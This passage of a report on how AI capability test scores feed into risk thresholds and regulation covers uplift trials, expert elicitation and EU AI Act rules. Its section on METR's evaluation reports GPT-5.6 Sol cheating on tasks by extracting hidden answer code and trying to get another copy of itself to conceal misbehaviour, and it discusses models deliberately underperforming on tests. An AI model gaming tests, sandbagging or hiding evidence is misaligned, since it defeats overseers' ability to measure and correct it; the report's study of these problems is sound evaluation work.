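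This would be a very demanding rule, since Barnett and Thiergart also think that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well. If a regulator applied it strictly, a low score could never lead to release, and testing could only add reasons to stop. Requiring developers to state their assumptions is easier to defend. A regulator could then see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, even if the regulator didn't halt development every time the answer was unclear.

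Companies and evaluators have looked for a safety margin instead of a proven upper bound. Anthropic has to apply stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below it. The evaluation non-profit METR used a margin in 2025 when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or means of acting that would greatly affect the risk. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It didn't need to find the model's exact limit, because even the top of the range, just under six hours, is far short of what automating AI research would require.

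A margin helps only if it is larger than the gain from better elicitation. The GPT-4 Turbo result suggests that this gain can be large, at least on tasks where tools and repeated attempts matter. The gain is probably smaller on simple knowledge questions, which is one reason to use them to rule capabilities out.

### What STREAM asks of model reports

Readers can judge the reasoning in a company's report more easily if the company states how it interprets each score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for this purpose. Its 28 criteria cover chemical and biology benchmarks in the reports that companies publish with new models. A report earns a full point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

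One criterion requires a company to say, at a minimum, whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, the company has to give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, explain them briefly, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems. Novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60 per cent. A score below 60 would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability, because answering the questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60 or above would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and would call for more testing. Even a score of 100 per cent would not establish that the model is dangerous. According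 to the sample report, about 30 per cent of the questions also cover techniques that most attackers wouldn't need.

Another criterion requires the company to say what evidence would have significantly changed its overall conclusion about the model, and whether it had put its interpretation on record with the public or a credible outside body. If the company can't name any such evidence, readers have good reason to doubt that its tests informed the decision.

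A reassuring result may not last, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. STREAM therefore requires companies to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. For an open-weight model, they also have to look 12 to 24 months ahead.

The standard assesses reporting, so a company can meet it with poor tests. For example, the company might set its limit at 60 per cent when a model that scores 50 could already help an attacker. But if the company publishes the limit, outside experts can challenge it. They would have little basis for a challenge if the company published only the score.

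### When models pass the rule-out tests

An easy test can rule a capability out only while some models fail it. For example, nobody could use Mythos Preview's score on the Virology Capabilities Test to argue that the model lacked practical knowledge of virology. If every model in the invented example scored high on the easy test, each model's chance of being dangerous would stay at 20 per cent after the test.

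Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the problem mathematically:

usefulness of a question = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, so a question that is far too easy or far too hard does little to separate those models. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it has appeared in training data. A question with a z of 0.5 is half as useful as a fresh one of the same difficulty. As models improve, test-makers need harder questions, which fewer experts can write, so the cost of keeping a test useful rises. Esposito and Zhang derive this from assumptions about questions and costs, so it explains why tests wear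 out but not how fast.

Their formula is about telling the best models apart. A governance body often needs to know only whether one model is above or below a certain level, and an old test may still show this for a weaker model. A virology test that Mythos Preview passes easily could still show that a small open-weight model knows too little to help an attacker. Leaked questions also distort this judgment less than they distort rankings. They can make a weak model look strong, but a model that fails questions it may have seen in training is probably weak.

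Evaluators can build harder tests for the strongest models, as AISI did with Zero Energy, but that takes months. Meanwhile, companies have to decide how to treat models that have passed the old tests and may or may not be dangerous.

### Precautionary designations

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

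Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some of the outside experts who probed Opus 4 for dangerous behaviour said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

In the uplift trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent and those without it scored 25, according to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models. That is a ratio of 2.53, close to Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true scores lay at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the limit.

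Other results were more reassuring. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Opus 4 also did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks.

Anthropic relied on judgement to get from these results to its decision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". That claim is much weaker than saying that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, and the evidence supports it better. Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the risk of bioweapons at all. Such doubts weaken a claim that a model is safe or dangerous more than a claim that nobody can tell.

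The tests may not have led Anthropic to apply ASL-3. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. The tests were more relevant to Anthropic's conclusions that Opus 4 didn't need the still stricter ASL-4 protections and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was well short of the ASL-3 threshold. Sonnet 4's ratio in the uplift trial was 1.70.

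OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In both cases the tests did not establish whether the model had reached the threshold.

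By July 2026 the High level was no longer unusual. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both areas, including Luna, the cheapest. A regulator therefore can't use the label to tell which of the three is most dangerous.

OpenAI's next designation began on 7 August 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. The August statement required only evidence compatible with the Critical level, whereas the September one required evidence that Astra had reached it. A regulator would want to know whether OpenAI had new results or had reinterpreted old ones, since only new results would add evidence about the model. AISI's result on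 Zero Energy supported the designation but came three months after it.

A chance of danger too small to justify withholding a model may still justify extra safeguards. Anthropic expected its new filters to block some legitimate requests, but it could still sell the model, and it said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed.

### An unstable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

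In June 2026 METR tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, could do software work. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model many tasks and estimates the time horizon from how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

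METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or break its rules to score better. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
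|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The range is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. METR reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and The Decoder reported that only five take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

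The problem had appeared before Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability.

METR's standard method gives the most cautious lower bound, because it credits Sol only with work it did within the rules. But if Sol could have solved some of the tasks on which it broke the rules honestly, marking them as failures understates its ability. The right way to count these tasks also depends on the threat being assessed. Finding the answers shouldn't count as evidence that Sol could replace AI researchers, though its ability to get at hidden code might concern someone worried about hacking.

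METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement couldn't have established it. A regulator relying on the conclusion would be relying partly on scores supplied by the model's developer.

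OpenAI also had to approve the publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR used different kinds of evidence in later work. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. In November, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

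METR's update included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

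That failure could help rule out fully automated AI research, if such research requires the kind of judgement the task tests. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller but still serious speed-up. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from the same month, which suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### Models that recognise or underperform on tests

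A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with aims its developers didn't intend might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Its developers would then give it too little protection. A low score from such a model wouldn't establish an upper bound on its abilities, however good the tasks and tools were.

Running more tests may not reveal an ability that a model is hiding, because the model may hide it in all of them. Evaluators can instead retrain the model on examples of the task to bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software flaws, say, where people can supply the examples. It can't work for abilities that go beyond what people know how to do, because no one has examples.

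Evaluators can also look for inconsistent scores. If a model solves hard problems in molecular biology but fails simple questions about viruses, it may be refusing to answer or deliberately underperforming, or its training may not have covered viruses. Until evaluators know which, they shouldn't use the low score to rule out a capability.

METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The cheating METR described raised Sol's scores, so it isn't evidence that Sol was hiding ability. But a model that can work out how a test operates has some of the ability it would need to score badly on purpose.

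OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, since more serious problems would probably have come to light too. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think ordinary testing before release can show whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better, because that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

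## How does a test score become an estimate of real-world risk?

To get from a test score to an estimate of risk, a governance body has to infer what the model can do, how much that ability would help a particular kind of attacker, how many more attacks would succeed as a result, and how much harm those attacks would cause. The score is direct evidence only of what the model can do. The other inferences depend on trials with people, records of past attacks and expert opinion.

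An inference is valid if the evidence supports its conclusion. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A study has internal validity if it supports the claimed relationship for the people and setting studied. For example, a trial can't show that a model improved people's work if the people who had the model were already better trained than those who didn't. A finding has external validity if it also holds for the people, places and times that the decision concerns. The table shows which kind matters most at each step.

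| Step | Validity most at stake | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score to ability | Construct | The score reflects memorised answers or awkward wording |
| Ability to uplift for an actor | Internal | The groups differ in something other than access to the model |
| Uplift to successful attacks | External | Real attackers, targets and obstacles differ from those in the study |
| Successful attacks to expected harm | External and construct | Past losses are a poor guide, or the figures leave out part of the harm |

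### From score to ability

People often treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is an inference, and that it depends on a theory of what being capable at the task means. Evaluators rarely state their theory. Most simply report the share of correct answers, which amounts to adopting classical test theory, a model that psychologists developed for examining people:

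observed score = true score + random error

Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions. But AI models also make systematic errors, which don't cancel out. Rewording a question, changing a setting or adding text earlier in the conversation can push the score in one direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for these effects:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

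Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of laboratory problems, but the format of the test lowers its score by 10 points. Repeating the test a thousand times in the same format will give a very precise but wrong estimate of 50 per cent, and can't reveal the error. Wording each question in several ways might reveal it, but most benchmarks have only one version of each question.

Models with the same average score can also have different skills. Suppose half of a test's questions are about growing cells and half are about assembling DNA. One model answers 60 per cent of each half correctly. Another answers all the cell questions correctly but only 20 per cent of the DNA questions, so it also scores 60 per cent overall. If a task requires one correct answer of each kind, and the answers are independent, the first model succeeds 36 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. A body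 worried about a task that needs both skills should want to see the two scores separately.

Leaked questions can inflate a score, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes how a score can understate risk. A model may fail a cyber test at a point that a person could easily get past, and the two together could then do something the model couldn't do alone.

### From ability to uplift

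People can also fail to make full use of a model's capabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, all on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with them.

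The comparison group makes this direct evidence of uplift, but the study's internal validity isn't perfect. It had only 57 participants, 10 of whom alternated between working with and without AI. Every participant knew which condition they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some people in the comparison group had secretly used AI. If they had, the measured uplift would be too small.

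For a decision about biological weapons, the larger uncertainty is whether an AI that helps people with written problems would also help them with physical work, because a novice with a perfect protocol can still contaminate a cell culture.

### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

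The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

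Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in. The result therefore has good internal validity, but it is imprecise because only nine people finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting novices' success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

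Some other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

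Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5 per cent chance that AI gave any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they could see that too few people had completed the tasks for the planned comparisons to be precise. This makes the result weaker evidence than a registered result with the same interval would be.

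The 1.42 is a prediction for one new task. The pooled model's estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas applying 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing the sequence. If nothing else in a threat model changed, and the trial's participants were typical of attackers, the interval would put AI's effect on expected harm between a fall of 31 per cent and a rise of 135 per cent.

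The trial indicates that the models of mid-2025 probably didn't make novices several times as likely to complete this sort of laboratory work within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. It also suggests that the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found with models from about the same time overstates the benefit in a laboratory. The two ratios measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much of the on-screen benefit is lost in laboratory work.

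Newer models might produce a different result. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held participants back when they assembled DNA. Mythos Preview could design DNA that assembles into working plasmids, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. Clumsy handling of cells may be harder for a chatbot to fix. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The later virology trial with Mythos Preview scored written work, so it doesn't settle how much the benefit in a laboratory has grown.

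The trial also does not show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect on the cell-growing task depended on participants' experience in biology, but nearly all participants had very little. A trained scientist might gain less because she already knows the basics, or more because she can recognise bad answers and ask better questions. It is also unclear how much AI would help people who have become better at using it since 2025.

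### From uplift to successful attacks

The participants in the laboratory trial had equipment, a list of materials and a legal place to work. A group working in secret may fail to get these, and then the model's help with laboratory work would make no difference.

On the other hand, an attacker who fails at one route may try another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a simple chain of probabilities underestimates the danger when a step has several possible routes. If the routes are independent and an attacker can try them all, the chance that the step succeeds is:

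P(step) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

With three routes that each work 10 per cent of the time, the step succeeds 27 per cent of the time. A body that considered only one route would underestimate the chance of success, for both this step and the whole attack, by a factor of almost three. This could happen even if the test of that one route had perfect construct validity.

Figures from one kind of attack may not apply to another. In one part of their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of taking over a company network using success rates for each step from a study of ransomware attacks on small companies, where different steps are the hardest. This gave an overall success rate of 8.4 per cent, but changing the rates for two steps shifted the result to between about 5 and about 12 per cent. The team therefore treated the figure as a placeholder and left it out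 of their totals.

They based the totals on how often models finished The Last Ones, a simulated network from AISI that has no defenders. They acknowledge that this isn't a direct estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

A model can also change how many people attempt an attack. If it makes an attack cheaper or easier, new groups may try it, and existing groups may attack more often. Capability evaluations provide almost no evidence about this, because it depends on what potential attackers want, what other options they have and how likely they think they are to get caught.

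### From successful attacks to expected harm

The last step combines the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 groups a year each attempt one attack, and each success causes $50 million of damage. Without the model, 2 per cent succeed, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. With the model, 5 per cent succeed, which raises the expected damage by $30 million, to $50 million a year.

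Suppose the 5 per cent is the average of estimates from five experts, who put the new success rate at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 per cent. The added damage then ranges from zero to $80 million a year. If the body's risk threshold is $50 million of added damage, the experts' figures don't establish whether the model is above or below it. The body would conclude that the model was below the threshold if it used the average, but not if it required every credible estimate to be below the threshold.

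Using the median estimate of 4 per cent instead of the mean lowers the added damage from $30 million to $20 million. If the body gives each expert equal weight, the mean is the right figure for expected harm, because one expert's fear of a much worse outcome should count. However, a single extreme estimate can then have a large effect on the result.

The threshold corresponds to a success rate of 7 per cent. At that rate, the 20 groups would cause $70 million of damage, $50 million more than before. Only the expert who said 10 per cent puts the rate that high. But this calculation assumes that the number of groups stays the same. If the model attracts another 10 groups and the success rate is 5 per cent, the added damage is $55 million, above the threshold even though the average estimate of the success rate hasn't changed.

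Uncertainty grows as the body multiplies more quantities together. Suppose it uses four factors and thinks each could be half or double its best estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be a quarter of the best estimate or four times as much. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16.

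Even past harm is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims don't report to it. The $500 billion estimate includes spending on cyber defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. A governance body has to decide whether this estimate covers the harm it wants to prevent before it can say how much a model adds to that harm.

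### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

Nobody can run a realistic trial of criminals attacking hospitals, so researchers ask experts to estimate the probabilities they can't measure. Malcolm Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, developed a method for basing those estimates on benchmark results. For each step of an attack, the experts estimate how likely attackers are to succeed if they have a model that can solve a given test problem, then do the same for harder problems. When a new model comes out, researchers use its benchmark result to choose among these estimates.

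*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, covered a single step of a cyberattack. In its scenario, a cybercrime group has already used a targeted email to get into a large company's systems and now has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25 per cent.

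The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it together and revised it, all within 15 minutes per puzzle.

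The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They removed responses from two people who had misunderstood what to estimate. In the remaining answers, the estimated chance of success was 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Much of that spread came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The groups had the same data about the models, so more puzzle results wouldn't have settled the argument. A trial in which people try to build something closer to real malware might have settled it.

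*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nine complete attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario includes the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The paper uses public data and expert reviews to estimate each factor without AI, then estimates how AI would change it.

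According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts have to infer what wider abilities a model has if it can solve a particular test problem, and which of those abilities would help an attacker. They give their estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. The discussion can expose misunderstandings, but the experts don't have to agree.

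This takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part each had to give 50 sets of estimates for just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Every set included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges thousands of times, multiplying them together each time, to produce a range for the total harm. Each draw used only one expert's figures, so that if an expert was pessimistic about every factor, the total would reflect it.

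For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They compared its answers with the human ones for the ransomware scenario. The probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

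The nine human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the test problems got harder. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

The best models of late 2025 appeared to increase the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated harm fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, with less allowance for very bad outcomes, which lowered the average. The decrease therefore comes partly from the method, and a government shouldn't take it as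 evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

The best models have since neared the top of the scale, solving about 93 per cent of Cybench by July 2026. Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their own model for that reason. The relevant estimates are now those for a model that can solve nearly every task, and the human experts disagreed most about these.

### Do the numbers help?

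Supporters of numerical estimates argue that a body needs them to set limits and notice when a model is approaching those limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies this argument to cyberattacks and proposes a network of linked probabilities that evaluators can update as new test results come in. Murray and colleagues add that a body can't tell whether safeguards are sufficient without estimating how much they reduce the risk. They point out that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal judgements to numbers over several decades.

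The comparison with nuclear power is a better reason to try to estimate AI risk numerically than to trust the current figures. Nuclear engineers can count how often a valve fails and correct their estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in the success of real attacks, which is why they need experts. Nine experts could agree and all be wrong, and there may be no attack data to reveal the error for years.

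Officials may also receive an estimate without its caveats. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions until someone has validated them. An official who sees only the average from the ransomware model wouldn't know that simulated experts sometimes produced a result less than a tenth as large. Her choice of experts could determine whether the estimated risk crosses a threshold.

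Anterola and colleagues used such a model to estimate that public access to an AI system as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. The estimate is far less exact than it looks, because they chose the inputs themselves and the baseline could be a fifth as large or twice as large. About three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime because of how they divided up the baseline.

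They therefore put little weight on the exact figure and claim only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year. That claim holds even with the lowest baseline, which gives a total of about $13.6 billion, or if AI helps defenders enough to cancel all the extra low-skill crime, which leaves about $18 billion. But it still depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers, and a reader who thinks that effect is close to zero has no reason to accept it. The $1 billion threshold is also an awkward comparison, because it comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total.

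For biological attacks, the same authors declined to give a figure because they thought the evidence was too thin. That was probably wise, because a figure for the whole chain would have had to include steps for which there are hardly any tests, and readers might have given it as much weight as the cyber estimate.

The uncertainty remains, however, when officials refuse to use numbers. Officials who agree that a model could "significantly help" an attacker may have very different probabilities in mind, and the wording can hide the difference. Experts in the SaferAI pilot had to write down a percentage, which made it clear that they disagreed about what the puzzles measured. A body that must weigh the harm against the downsides of restricting a model, as the action threshold requires, makes a rough numerical judgement even if it never writes one down.

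Numerical estimates are more reliable when a body compares two models in the same scenario. If one model raises the success rate to 5 per cent and another raises it to 6, the second leads to 20 per cent more expected harm. Errors in the number of groups or the damage per attack don't change that percentage, provided that both models attract the same number of attackers. Those errors do affect a comparison between either model and a limit in dollars.

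When a body does have to apply such a limit, it can ask experts narrower questions. In the invented example, it needs to know only whether the new success rate is above 7 per cent and whether the model would attract new groups. It doesn't matter whether the rate is 3 per cent or 6, because the added damage is below $50 million in both cases. Four of the five experts put the rate below 7 per cent, so the body could ask the fifth what evidence led her to 10 per cent and whether a trial could check it.

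## How do laws and company policies tie test results to thresholds?

The main laws on advanced AI models rely on the amount of computing used in training, on broad descriptions of danger, or on rules that developers write for themselves. They don't require anyone to estimate a model's expected harm and compare it with a limit such as the $50 million in that example. Company policies mostly describe abilities that would call for stronger protections. Whether a test result matters under any of these rules depends on the wording of the threshold, who judges whether a model has reached it, and what they can do next.

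### Classifying a model under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This roughly means that the models' advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission has four decisions to make, each with its own legal test.

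| Decision | Legal test | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a model as posing systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52) | Its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute; or the Commission designates it | Training compute; comparisons with leading models; number of users |
| Judge whether the provider has met its duties (Article 55) | The provider evaluated the model by state-of-the-art methods, mitigated the risks, reported serious incidents and secured the model | Test methods and records; incident reports; security measures |
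| Open an evaluation (Article 92) | The provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Gaps in documents; expert warnings; results that raise suspicion |
| Require mitigation, restriction or withdrawal (Article 93) | For mitigation, a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an Article 92 evaluation; for any measure, that it is necessary and appropriate | The Commission's own evaluation, including evidence on safeguards and use |

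Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model can meet it without being dangerous, and a small model that is very good at designing viruses might not meet it.

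The Commission can designate such a model after assessing the criteria in Annex XIII as a whole. These include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. A capability evaluation can help the Commission judge the model's autonomy, but not its number of users.

Most models reach the systemic-risk category through the compute threshold, which nobody has to test a model to apply. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

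training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. But under Recital 111, the total also includes the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training after the main run). Another 2 × 10²⁴ operations of that kind would put the model above the threshold.

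A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and it presents its arguments with the notification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities.

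A low score can therefore change the classification if it shows that the model falls well short of the leading models. A high score leaves the model classified because the Act already presumes that it qualifies, and an inconclusive score does too because the Commission has to reject arguments that the provider hasn't substantiated. Evidence is harder to gather before training, when a company may know how much compute it will use but has no finished model to test, so it may have to rely on smaller models and forecasts.

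The compute threshold is also out of date, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An internal Commission note prioritized reviewing the threshold in 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The official text still set the threshold at 10²⁵ at the end of July.

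If the compute threshold stays the same, it will cover more models that are well behind the most capable ones. More providers will then have reason to contest their classification, and the Commission will have to judge more of the capability evidence that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking compliance and opening an evaluation

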